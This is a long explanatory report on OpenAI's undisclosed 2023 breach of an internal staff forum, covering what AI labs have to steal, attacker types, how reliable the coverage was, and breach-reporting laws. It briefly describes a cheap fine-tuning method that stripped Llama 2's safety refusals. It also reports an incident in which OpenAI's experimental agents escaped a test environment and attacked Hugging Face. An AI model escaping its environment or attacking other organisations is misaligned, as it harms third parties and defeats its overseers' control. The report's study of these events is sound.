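# OpenAI's undisclosed 2023 breach and the disputes over its security

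## What does an AI company have that a spy would want?

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. In early 2023 an intruder got into its internal messaging system and took details of how its AI systems were designed. Executives told staff in April 2023, but the public didn't know until the New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. A few months earlier, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who had told the board of directors in a memo that the company's security was inadequate against foreign spies. Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about whether it fired him because of the memo.

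How serious all this looks depends on what OpenAI had to lose, and on who might have wanted it.

### OpenAI in early 2023

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. By 2019 its leaders had realised that the research would need very large sums of money, so they created a for-profit subsidiary with a cap on what investors could earn, as Fortune (2023) recounted. The nonprofit's board stayed in control. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, since a reorganisation in October 2025.

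ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and more than a million people tried it within five days. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023, a record for a consumer application, according to Hu (2023), in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*. OpenAI, the company behind it, had only around 300 staff and a reported valuation of $29 billion, according to Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*. Internal documents showed projected 2022 revenue of just under $30 million against expenses of about $545 million, three quarters of which went on computing and data. OpenAI was privately held, and its largest backer, Microsoft, announced a further investment that January, reportedly worth up to $10 billion. OpenAI trained all its models on Microsoft's Azure cloud (OpenAI, 2023), so its most valuable files sat in another company's data centres.

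That winter, OpenAI was already testing GPT-4, which was stronger than the model the public was using. Developers often hold such models back for months. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) pointed to a system with gold-medal results in mathematics that OpenAI kept internal while it began selling the weaker GPT-5. A thief who breaks in during those months can therefore steal something that no customer can buy.

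### Four things to steal

Customer data is the most familiar target. At a chatbot company it includes names, email addresses, payment details and whatever people have typed into the chatbot. Most of it sits on servers the company owns or rents, and some is on customers' own machines. Fortune (2024) reported that in July 2024 the engineer Pedro José Pereira Vieito pointed out that the Mac version of ChatGPT was saving conversations as plain text, which anyone who broke into the computer could read, and that OpenAI then encrypted them. Stolen customer data is useful for fraud, blackmail or watching particular people, but it gives little help to anyone trying to build a model. Victims can undo some of the damage by changing passwords or cancelling cards, but they cannot make a stolen conversation private again.

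Source code is the text of the programs that engineers write, including the software that runs ChatGPT and the software that trains new models. Many technology companies keep most of their code in a single store called a monorepo, and engineers have working copies on their laptops. Anyone who steals the code gets working software and learns how the company's systems fit together, which could help with another break-in. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, listed Google and Microsoft among organisations that had invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches; at Microsoft, hackers took source code. After such a theft, a company can fix the flaws that the code exposes and replace any passwords left in it. The thieves still have their copy, but it becomes outdated as engineers rewrite the original.

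Algorithmic insights are the methods and design know-how behind the models, such as a better network design, a cleaner way of filtering training text, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. They are found in code, documents, messages between colleagues and people's heads. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a second RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reports that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms alone halved the computing power language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months, close to a threefold gain each year. A rival who steals the methods gets that gain without doing the research.

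The same study gives the hypothetical example of a competitor that obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique of training a model on people's judgements of its answers, before researchers published it. The competitor would have had no model to run, but it could have improved every language model it trained from then on. A training method is of little use without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though a thief who lacks them might sell it to someone who has them. Nobody can take back an insight once it is out, but it loses value as rivals discover the same thing or something better, which takes weeks for some insights and years for others.

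Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* describes them as a file or series of files, and they have to sit on networked machines to be useful. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, a model OpenAI released openly, consist of about 117 billion numbers and take up 60.8 gibibytes, which fits on a memory stick. By June 2024, more than a year after the intrusion, OpenAI kept its research weights in Azure storage and required more than one person to approve access, according to its *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024). A thief who copies the weights can run the model straight away, and the developer cannot switch the copy off.

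OpenAI's 2024 post lists weights and "algorithmic secrets" among the assets it has to protect. Aschenbrenner, the company's best-known critic on security, picked out the same two in Situational Awareness, the essay series he published that June, after his dismissal. He and OpenAI disagree about how well the company has protected them.

### The price of a weights file

GPT-4 shows why a model's weights are worth stealing. Training it took thousands of GPU-years (GPUs are the chips that do the computation) and reportedly cost $78 million. By the estimate RAND used, its weights take up terabytes, which fit on a handful of ordinary hard drives. RAND put the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process, so text the length of a 100,000-word book would cost less than 70 cents. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture,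 the structure the weights fit into, but might be able to work it out from the weights themselves.

The thief does not have to accept the developer's restrictions. A company that runs its own model can watch how customers use it and close accounts. It also trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, but that training is stored in the weights, where anyone who holds them can alter it. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research and earlier helped build Anthropic's security team, described an experiment that did this to Daniel Filan in *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, a podcast episode from April 2024. Ladish's team took a version of Llama 2, which Meta had released openly after considerable work on its safety training. They used a model with broken safeguards to write harmful questions with full answers, then trained Llama 2 on those examples. For a couple of hundred dollars, this largely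 removed the refusals and preserved the model's ability to follow instructions. The same approach worked on a version about five times larger, still for under a couple of hundred dollars.

Ladish said the result was not very dangerous, because Llama 2 was "not that smart". The experiment is evidence that the safeguards cost little to remove. The resulting harm depends on the model, and in 2024 informed people still thought it would be small. Daniela Amodei, president of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, told the New York Times that year that the theft of her company's latest model would probably not be hugely harmful to society. Sella Nevo, lead author of RAND's report on weights, told VentureBeat it was plausible that models would have "significant national security importance" within two years.

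A company cannot get its model weights back once they leak, as Meta found in early 2023. It offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who asked for them, and within a couple of weeks somebody had posted a link that let anyone download them.

A stolen file contains a single model, which doesn't improve after the theft and loses value as newer models appear. This is why Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some insights more strategically valuable than any single model, because those insights help a rival build the next one.

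Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, which copies some of the stronger model's ability without taking its weights or any other file from the developer's servers. A paying customer can do it by asking a great many questions and saving the answers.

### Why insights are harder to fence in

The size of a weights file helps defenders, because a security team can look for terabytes leaving the network. Most employees who use a model also never need to be able to copy it. But an insight may be only a few lines of code or a couple of sentences. Experts at a RAND workshop in May 2025 thought an idea as compact as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

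A spy can also steal an insight from several places. The recipe for a training run may be in the code, in a planning document and in the memory of the engineers who wrote both. An intruder can copy the code, a visitor can photograph the document on a screen, and a friendly stranger at a conference can draw the idea out of an engineer, who may not notice. The workshop's participants worried most about human channels like these, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical controls alone cannot deal with them.

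Their report's central remedy is compartmentalisation, which means letting each person see only what the job requires. This hampers a research lab, because researchers make progress by telling one another what worked, and a forum for doing so is useful because many colleagues can read it. The 2023 intruder got into such a forum. According to The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a reprint of the New York Times report, the intruder stole details from online discussions of OpenAI's latest technologies but never reached the systems on which OpenAI develops and stores its models. On that account, OpenAI lost algorithmic insights but not model weights.

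### Who would try

A lone hacker has little money and few helpers, and usually goes after poorly secured systems. Such a hacker is still a threat, because almost anyone can exploit exposed passwords and misconfigured systems, or fool an employee with a plausible email.

RAND describes a capable criminal group as roughly ten experienced professionals working for several months on a budget of up to $1 million. Most criminal groups want something they can turn into cash, such as customer records or files to hold for ransom, although industrial spies with similar resources may want a competitor's designs.

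An insider is someone with legitimate access who steals, leaks or sabotages. Insiders may have no hacking skill, but they already have the access that an outside attacker is trying to get. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

State actors are intelligence services, militaries and the groups that work for them. They can spend years on one target, intercept communications, and bribe or blackmail staff, so a state's best route into a company may be through an employee. RAND grades attackers on a five-step scale of operational capacity. At the top step, a leading state puts the equivalent of 1,000 specialists and up to $1 billion into a single operation. Many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of such operations they knew about had never become public.

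Outsiders often find it hard to tell what kind of attacker was responsible. A private hacker can sell stolen material to a government, and a government can hire a criminal group. Knowing who stole the material therefore may not show where it ends up.

### The main events in order

- **Early 2023:** An intruder gets into OpenAI's internal messaging and takes details of its technology.
- **April 2023:** Executives tell employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting.
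- **July 2023:** OpenAI announces its superalignment team, a group to work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.
- **November 2023:** The nonprofit board fires Sam Altman as chief executive, and he returns within days.
- **April 2024:** OpenAI fires Leopold Aschenbrenner.
- **June 2024:** Aschenbrenner speaks about his dismissal and OpenAI's security on a podcast.
- **July 2024:** The New York Times reports the 2023 intrusion.

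## What happened in the 2023 intrusion, and how is it known?

Almost everything the public knows about the 2023 intrusion comes from the New York Times report of 4 July 2024, which other papers reprinted at different lengths. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024) includes a clause about OpenAI's board and the last sentence of a statement by an OpenAI spokesperson, both missing from the version in The Star, a Malaysian paper. The spokesperson's sentence is the closest the company came, in the article, to confirming the break-in on the record.

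### Two anonymous people

The Times relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because they were discussing sensitive company information. They said a hacker got into an online forum where employees discussed new technology and took details of designs from the discussions, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI keeps and builds its models. Executives told staff at an all-hands meeting in the San Francisco offices in April 2023, and also told the board. They did not tell the public, reasoning that the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners. They also saw no danger to national security, since they took the hacker to be a private individual who had "no known ties" to any foreign government.

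The Times did not explain how its two sources knew this. They may have worked on the response to the break-in, or they may only have attended the all-hands meeting. Their agreement would strongly support the story if each had examined the evidence separately. But if both only heard the presentation, they would be good witnesses to what executives told the staff, and could only repeat what the executives had found out and chosen to share about the break-in itself.

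The Times also gave little detail about what the hacker took, and named no model or method. "Details about the design" of AI technologies could mean a full training recipe or a passing remark about why an experiment failed.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

Liz Bourgeois, an OpenAI spokesperson, confirmed the incident on the record in a statement to the Times. Responding to Leopold Aschenbrenner's criticisms, she objected to how he had described the company's security and "notably this incident", which she said OpenAI had dealt with and reported to its board before he joined. In her published remarks, she did not dispute the anonymous sources' account or confirm its details.

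OpenAI said slightly more over the next few days. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a spokesperson emailed the technology news site TechRepublic that the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees in 2023. Business Insider received much the same wording, as did Fox Business (*Hacker accessed OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023 breach*). The phrase "underlying issue" implies that OpenAI traced the break-in to something specific that it could repair, but doesn't indicate whether that was a software flaw, a careless setting or a stolen password.

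The Times interviewed Matt Knight, then OpenAI's head of security and probably the executive best placed to describe the intrusion. In his published remarks, he discussed security in general and neither confirmed nor denied any detail of the break-in. He said that the company had started investing in security years before ChatGPT, and that hiring the best people from anywhere "comes with some risks".

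The claims therefore have quite different levels of support:

| Claim | Who stands behind it | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had a security incident in 2023 and told its board | Two anonymous people and a named spokesperson | Settled |
| Executives told staff in April 2023 | Two anonymous people for the month; OpenAI for the year | Very likely |
| A hacker entered a staff forum and took design details | Two anonymous people | Likely; OpenAI's published replies do not contest it |
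| The hacker took no customer or partner information | Two anonymous people, giving the executives' reasons for silence | Likely, but it rests on OpenAI's own inquiry |
| The hacker did not reach the systems that hold the models | Two anonymous people | Likely, with the same weakness |
| The hacker did not get the source code | An unattributed photo caption | Plausible |
| The hacker was a private individual | Two anonymous people, describing what executives believed | Good evidence of the belief, weak evidence of the fact |

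It is hard to establish what a hacker did not do. Investigators search the logs, which record who connected to which system and when, for signs of the intruder. Finding none means less if the logs are incomplete, or if the intruder used an employee's account and behaved like that employee. OpenAI used more careful language about a later, unrelated attack, writing in *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) that it had "found no evidence" of access to user data. The Times account of the 2023 intrusion is more categorical, and readers cannot tell how good the logs behind it were.

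### Mistakes in the retellings

Dozens of articles about the breach can look like independent sources even when they repeat one report. The Reuters version, published by Insurance Journal as *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024), credited the Times and noted that OpenAI had not immediately responded to a request for comment. Other writers were less careful, and some of their mistakes change the account of what happened.

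The Times dated the break-in only to "early last year" (2023) and reported that executives told staff about it at a meeting in April. The most common mistake in other coverage is to date the theft itself to April 2023, as Tech.co's *Why Did OpenAI Keep Its 2023 Hack Secret From The Public?*, TheBlaze's *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets in 2023* and IoT World Today's *OpenAI Failed to Report 2023 Hack, No Customer Data Taken* all did. Verdict's *Hacker stole OpenAI's internal AI details in 2023* said executives learned of the breach in April, but the Times gave no date for their discovery. All four articles make it look as if OpenAI told its employees almost at once. It may have, but the interval between the break-in and the meeting could have been anything from days to more than three months.

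The board's briefing has no firm date either. Digital Trends' *OpenAI never disclosed that hackers cracked its internal messaging system* dated both the briefing and the staff meeting to April, but the Times gave that month only for the meeting. OpenAI said in an emailed statement that both took place in 2023.

Several writers also presented the executives' belief about the hacker as more certain than it was. GZERO Media's *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us* stated as fact that the hacker was a private individual. Verdict still reported a belief but dropped the word "known", so that "no known ties" to a foreign government became no ties. Business Insider attributed the private-individual description to the company, which would make it firmer than anonymous hearsay, though Business Insider may only have been repeating the Times account. Jackson wrote of "hackers", and Morris (2024),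 in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, of "offenders", although the Times described one hacker throughout. The plurals are probably loose writing, but they suggest an organised group, for which there is no public evidence.

SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* (2024) and Paganini's *Hackers stole OpenAI secrets in a 2023 security breach* (2024) both reported that OpenAI said nobody had accessed its source code. The Times article contains no such statement from the company. The claim probably comes from the photo caption, printed in The Star, which contrasted the exposed discussions with "the code behind the company's systems". Digital Trends described the untouched systems as storing "the actual GPT code and user data", which is more specific than anything the two anonymous people are reported to have said. Even if the caption is right, engineers paste snippets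 of code into messages, so a reader of the forum could have seen some.

The Times account does not mention model weights. The conclusion that the hacker failed to get them is inferred from the claim that the hacker did not reach the systems that hold the models. The inference is reasonable, because a weights file would normally be stored on those systems and not in a discussion forum, but it depends on that claim being true.

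According to United Nations University's *The Hidden Threat to AI*, OpenAI discovered the breach when the hacker extracted information from the forum. The Times reported nothing about the discovery, and the university's account may be only an inference from the order of events.

### A possible second incident

The Times wrote that Aschenbrenner had "alluded to the breach" on a podcast in June 2024. If he did, he would be a third source for the intrusion, and a named one. But his chronology is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's.

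According to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about security and showed it to a few colleagues and members of the leadership. He said OpenAI suffered a major security incident a few weeks later. Bourgeois said OpenAI had dealt with the 2023 intrusion before Aschenbrenner joined. He would have circulated an internal memo only after joining, so if both have the order of events right, they were describing different incidents. Or they may have meant the same break-in, and one of them misremembered or misdescribed when it happened.

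The published accounts don't show whether the incident Aschenbrenner described on the podcast was the forum break-in or a different one. His remarks are therefore not safe corroboration of the break-in, which may not have been the only serious incident at OpenAI before it fired him in April 2024. This uncertainty also undermines the claim in several retellings that the break-in prompted him to write to the board. Morris wrote that it did, but the Times said only that he wrote to the board afterwards.

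### Later testimony and reporting

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board in April 2023 and might know more about the intrusion, testified in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Click2Houston's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reported that they spoke about the board's decision to fire Sam Altman in November 2023, a separate matter from what executives had told them about a hacker that spring.

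That autumn, a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026), drew on five people familiar with the company's practices. They said OpenAI had in the past kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-storage service, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Some employees worried that a determined outsider could find crucial information there. One of the five, and OpenAI itself, said the company had since restricted access to sensitive work.

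This makes the Times story easier to believe, because it shows that a messaging system at OpenAI could hold far more than office chat. But it doesn't identify the forum. The Times referred to "internal messaging systems" without naming a product, so saying the hacker got into Slack would be a guess. No fuller account of the break-in itself seems to have come out since July 2024.

### What nobody has explained

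OpenAI has published only a few sentences about the 2023 intrusion, and they omit most of what an outsider would need to judge it. In its notice about the 2026 attack, by contrast, the company named the compromised software, a widely used open-source library called TanStack, and told users of its Mac apps to update by 12 June.

The largest gap in the public account is how the hacker got in. The hacker might have tricked an employee into giving up a password, bought one that had already leaked, or exploited a previously unknown flaw in the forum's software. A beginner can manage the first two, but the last may take expertise. Without knowing the method, outsiders cannot tell how strong OpenAI's defences were at the time, whether the same method would have worked on other systems, or whether the repair was adequate.

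OpenAI hasn't said how long the hacker had access. The hacker might have read a handful of discussions in an hour, or could have spent several weeks copying years of old ones and following new ones as researchers wrote them. It is therefore impossible to estimate how much information the hacker took, and there is no basis for calling the intrusion either a "minor breach" or a "massive theft".

How the company noticed is just as unclear. An automatic alarm may have gone off, an employee may have spotted a strange login, an outsider may have tipped OpenAI off, or the hacker may have got in touch. An alarm would be some evidence that OpenAI's monitoring worked, while a message from the hacker would suggest that it didn't, since a quieter intruder might have stayed unnoticed. Until more is known, the intrusion isn't evidence that OpenAI would have caught a more careful spy, or that it would have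 missed one.

The value of the loss depends on which designs the forum exposed, which is harder to determine because the date of the intrusion is vague. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Somebody reading the forum in January might have learned about the model weeks before the public saw it, while somebody reading in late March might have found early ideas for its successors. Nobody outside the company can work out whether, or how much, a competitor could have gained from the theft.

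OpenAI may have had very good evidence that the hacker was a private individual, such as a name or an exchange of messages, or it may have had little more than an absence of anything pointing to a government. The phrase "no known ties" would be accurate however thoroughly the company had looked. According to the Times, OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, so investigators with access to secret intelligence had no report from the company to compare with their own files. This record does not rule out a state's involvement, but it gives no positive reason to suspect it either. The employees who brought up China were worried about what it could do in future, and the Times did not report that any of them thought it was behind this break-in.

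OpenAI has not said what became of the stolen material, and it is unclear whether the company tried to find out. The hacker may have kept it, deleted it, shown it to friends or sold it. Even if OpenAI's executives described the break-in honestly to employees and were right about who did it, they may not have known where the copies went. A private individual with no ties to any government in April 2023 could still have found a buyer in May. The breach may therefore have been worse than OpenAI told its employees, although SecurityWeek told its readers that "we must assume" it was not.

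## Should OpenAI have told the public or the authorities?

According to the two anonymous sources, OpenAI's executives kept quiet about the breach because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners and seemed to be a private individual who posed no threat to national security. Whether those reasons were good enough depends on who else had an interest in knowing and how sure OpenAI could be of who the hacker was.

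### Nothing about customers

The breach exposed no customer data, which is a good reason not to warn every ChatGPT user. People can act if they learn that someone has stolen their password or card number, but they can do nothing about a stolen discussion of model design. OpenAI seems to have taken a similar view, because it did tell the public about an incident that affected customers. On 20 March 2023 a software bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations and may have exposed some subscribers' payment details, and the company published an explanation four days later.

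The US government also had a stake in OpenAI's secrets. It was already restricting exports of advanced chips to China, partly to slow China's progress in AI. GZERO Media pointed out that Washington would need to change its approach if Beijing could steal what it needed from companies with lax security. Officials could not judge that risk well without knowing about break-ins. When Sam Altman testified before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, about a month after the staff meeting, senators considering how to regulate AI companies had no public report of the intrusion to ask about.

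### A private individual

Even if the executives were right that the hacker was a private individual, their conclusion does not follow, because such a person can still sell stolen information to a government. A break-in by a private individual also reflected badly on OpenAI's defences. According to GZERO Media, some employees realised at once that if one could get in, so could China.

The executives may also have been wrong about who the hacker was. A company investigating a break-in starts with its own records, which may show which account the intruder used, when they logged in and from what internet addresses. But intruders can work through a rented server or a hijacked computer, so an address may lead to a machine whose owner knows nothing about the attack. The server's rental firm may know who paid for it, but it has little reason to tell the hacked company, which would usually need a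 court's help to get the records.

The FBI can obtain subpoenas and search warrants, ask foreign police for help, check with intelligence agencies, and compare an intruder's methods with those in other cases. A private security firm can make some of the same comparisons because it has investigated attacks on many clients, but it cannot search a suspect's home or read secret intelligence.

A company can identify a suspect while the suspect's purpose remains unclear, as a case from October 2026 shows. OpenAI found a recording device hidden in a conference room and traced it to one of its engineers, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The FBI said that a camera later recorded the engineer checking behind the television where the device had been. The engineer has been charged but not convicted, and the criminal complaint did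 not explain what the engineer might have wanted to do with the recordings.

A company can often work out how an intruder got in on its own, without law enforcement, but it is much less likely to learn who the intruder works for. Unless OpenAI had unusually good evidence in 2023, "no known ties" was a poor basis for ruling out a foreign government.

### The law in early 2023

By 2023 every American state had a law requiring companies to tell residents when someone took certain kinds of personal information about them. The usual trigger is a name together with something like a Social Security number, or a bank account number and its access code. European data protection law defines personal data more broadly and generally gives a company 72 hours to tell a regulator about a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. Because these laws cover only personal information, the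 theft of a training method alone does not trigger them, however valuable the method is.

In July 2023, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, adopted a rule that does cover stolen trade secrets, but it did not apply to OpenAI's breach. The rule has never bound private companies, and OpenAI was private at the time. Companies also did not have to comply until December 2023, eight months after OpenAI told its staff about the breach. Under the rule, a listed company must announce a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The US attorney general can delay an announcement that would put national security or public safety at substantial risk.

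OpenAI also didn't have to call the FBI, because American law doesn't generally require victims to report crimes. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks to the federal government, but in early 2023 officials had not yet written the regulations needed to put the requirement into effect.

Based on the reported facts, no disclosure law applied. OpenAI's contracts may have required it to tell a partner such as Microsoft privately, but there is no public evidence of such a requirement.

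### The same break-in under today's rules

Suppose the intrusion happened again in January 2027. A hacker reads OpenAI's staff forum and takes details of designs, but does not reach the systems that hold the models, and nobody is hurt. OpenAI might not have to report this, even though several laws now require AI developers to report incidents.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 used about a fifth of that, so the law might not have covered OpenAI even if it had been in force in early 2023, but it does cover developers of today's largest models. Covered developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or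 serious injury.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, reproduces the law's text, which lists four kinds of critical safety incident. The only one that concerns theft applies when someone gains "unauthorized access" to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and this "results in death or bodily injury". The law defines a model weight as "a numerical parameter", which excludes a discussion of how to train a model. The forum break-in meets neither condition, because the hacker took no weights and nobody was hurt.

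The remaining categories do not cover the breach. They cover harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, resulting from something a frontier model does, such as helping to make a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without human supervision. In the breach, a person copied forum posts. SB 53 counts intangible property, so a lawyer might argue that stolen designs worth over $1 billion meet the property threshold, but the loss would still not have come from a model's actions.

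New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses the same words about weights and bodily injury, and it does not count a fall in the value of a company's shares as property damage. OpenAI would have nothing to report in New York either. The bill's deadline is shorter, at 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has happened or has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that one has. Large developers that fail to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

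The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. *Comparative overview of reporting requirements under EU data protection and cybersecurity laws*, by the law firm Kennedys, quotes the start of the Act's definition, "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system". The incident must also lead to harm, such as a death or serious damage to property. A hacker's access to a staff forum doesn't easily fit this definition.

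The Act's voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, comes closer to covering the breach. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives developers five days to report "a serious cybersecurity breach, including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights and cyberattacks". Its glossary widens exfiltration to cover "weights or associated assets" that an unauthorised actor accesses in, or transfers from, "their secure storage". The glossary doesn't define associated assets, so they could arguably include design documents. But a staff forum is hardly secure storage for a model, and the deadline applies only if the "involvement of their model" led to the breach. The 2023 intrusion would probably fall outside the reporting requirement.

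The Code would probably cover stolen weights even if nobody had been hurt. Some doubt remains because the Act's definitions take priority over the Code's, and the Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the Code leaves the criteria for reporting serious incidents open.

| Rule | Stolen insights | Stolen weights, nobody hurt | Deadline | Who receives the report |
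|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No duty | No duty | 15 days | State emergency office, in confidence |
| New York, RAISE Act | No duty | No duty | 72 hours | An office in the state's financial regulator, in confidence |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no duty | Probably a duty | Five days | EU AI Office |
| SEC rule, listed companies only | Duty if material | Duty if material | Four business days after the company decides it is material | The public |

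Even a reportable theft might never become public under the AI laws. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised, combined information once a year. The initial report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. A report under the European Code should include more, such as the start and end dates and the chain of events, with a root cause analysis in the final report. These are among the main details of the 2023 breach that OpenAI has never explained.

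### Why a theft has to hurt someone first

California's bill was broader before amendments limited some categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm", according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. New York also narrowed its RAISE Act. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* described an earlier version under which a compromise of model weights counted if it gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The governor then negotiated an amendment with lawmakers, who introduced it in January 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Under the new text, a compromise of model weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury.

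Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that this defeats the purpose of reporting, because the government will usually already know about an incident that has killed people or done enormous damage. They think model theft should be reportable even if it causes no harm, and that a law can cover many more incidents if it asks for only a brief report. Illinois has copied the definition, so all three state laws have this problem.

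The first big test of SB 53 came in July 2026, when OpenAI's experimental agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A state official told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The Office of Emergency Services added that legislators had not meant the law to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

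That is a fair defence of not requiring reports of intrusions like the one in 2023, which may have been trivial, but it is weak when model weights are stolen. The authorities have the best chance of preventing harm soon after a theft, before anyone has used the model to hurt people, and SB 53 does not require a report at that stage.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 so that it covered models still in training and cases where a model could get past another organisation's security and expose its "confidential information", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. These changes would address an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not a person stealing OpenAI's own secrets. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered new AI safety rules that September, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new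 AI safety plans* (2026). In Congress, Representative Greg Casar has called for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents", a phrase broad enough to include the 2023 break-in, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reported.

### The case for confidentiality

A company has good reason to delay announcing a breach until it has fixed the flaw, because an announcement invites other attackers to look for it. Even after the repair, it has reason to leave out technical details, which could reveal which systems hold valuable material. OpenAI has not said when it fixed the flaw behind the 2023 intrusion, but once it had, a short statement that someone had broken into a staff forum would have given attackers very little help.

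Early statements can also be wrong. Investigators may find after a week that the intruder took much more or much less than they first thought, and a company that keeps correcting itself will worry people and lose their trust. Arnold and Llerena suggest giving a bare notice first, and a full account once the emergency is over, if a quick report would interfere with handling the incident. An unfinished investigation can justify weeks or months of silence, but it is a poor explanation for the fifteen months between the staff meeting and the Times report, particularly as OpenAI had told its employees who it thought the hacker was.

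The worry about alarming users is harder to assess. Many people who saw a headline about a hack at OpenAI would have assumed that the hacker had their conversations, and some might have ignored a later, more important warning. But a company can say that it has found no sign of stolen customer data. It also has an interest in avoiding embarrassment, so outsiders should be suspicious when it decides that the news would only upset them.

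If companies must publish every security problem they find, they have a reason not to look very hard. Arnold and Llerena see a related danger with voluntary disclosure, because a company that volunteers information attracts more scrutiny than one that says nothing. They suggest letting companies combine and anonymise some reports, which would inform the government without punishing the company that found the problem.

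Public disclosure has benefits that a confidential report can't provide. Outside specialists can question a company's account, as many did within days of the Hugging Face attack. Customers can decide whether to trust the company with their secrets. A public statement in 2023 would also have let legislators ask how well AI companies protected their research more than a year before a newspaper reported the break-in.

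### Telling the FBI and other developers

OpenAI could have told the FBI about the breach in confidence, without announcing it publicly or publishing the contents of its forum. The bureau might have confirmed that the hacker was a private individual, linked the break-in to attacks elsewhere, or looked for the stolen material.

A company that reports an incident to the FBI loses some control over what happens next. Agents take up employees' time and may ask for sensitive records. An arrest usually leads to public court documents, but these don't have to name the victim. The complaint in the 2026 listening-device case, for example, did not identify OpenAI.

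The company could also have warned other AI developers. If the hacker had exploited a flaw in common software or tricked an employee, competitors might have been vulnerable to the same attack. A warning could have described the method and listed the suspicious internet addresses without mentioning any research. A 2015 federal law gave companies some protection from lawsuits when they shared this kind of technical information. OpenAI may have warned others in the industry, but the Times did not report whether it did.

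OpenAI's decision not to tell the public is defensible for the early weeks but becomes less so with time. Its decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend, even early on, because the executives treated the break-in as minor based on who they believed the hacker was, and the FBI was better placed than they were to check that.

### What OpenAI did in 2026

OpenAI was more open about its security problems in 2026, although others often knew about them already. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, and five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack had come from its own agents. OpenAI had not finished investigating, but said in a statement quoted by Common Dreams that it was sharing "preliminary findings at this stage to help defenders understand what happened". In 2023 it had done nearly the opposite. This time, however, the victim had already gone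 public, so OpenAI could have concealed only its own part in the attack.

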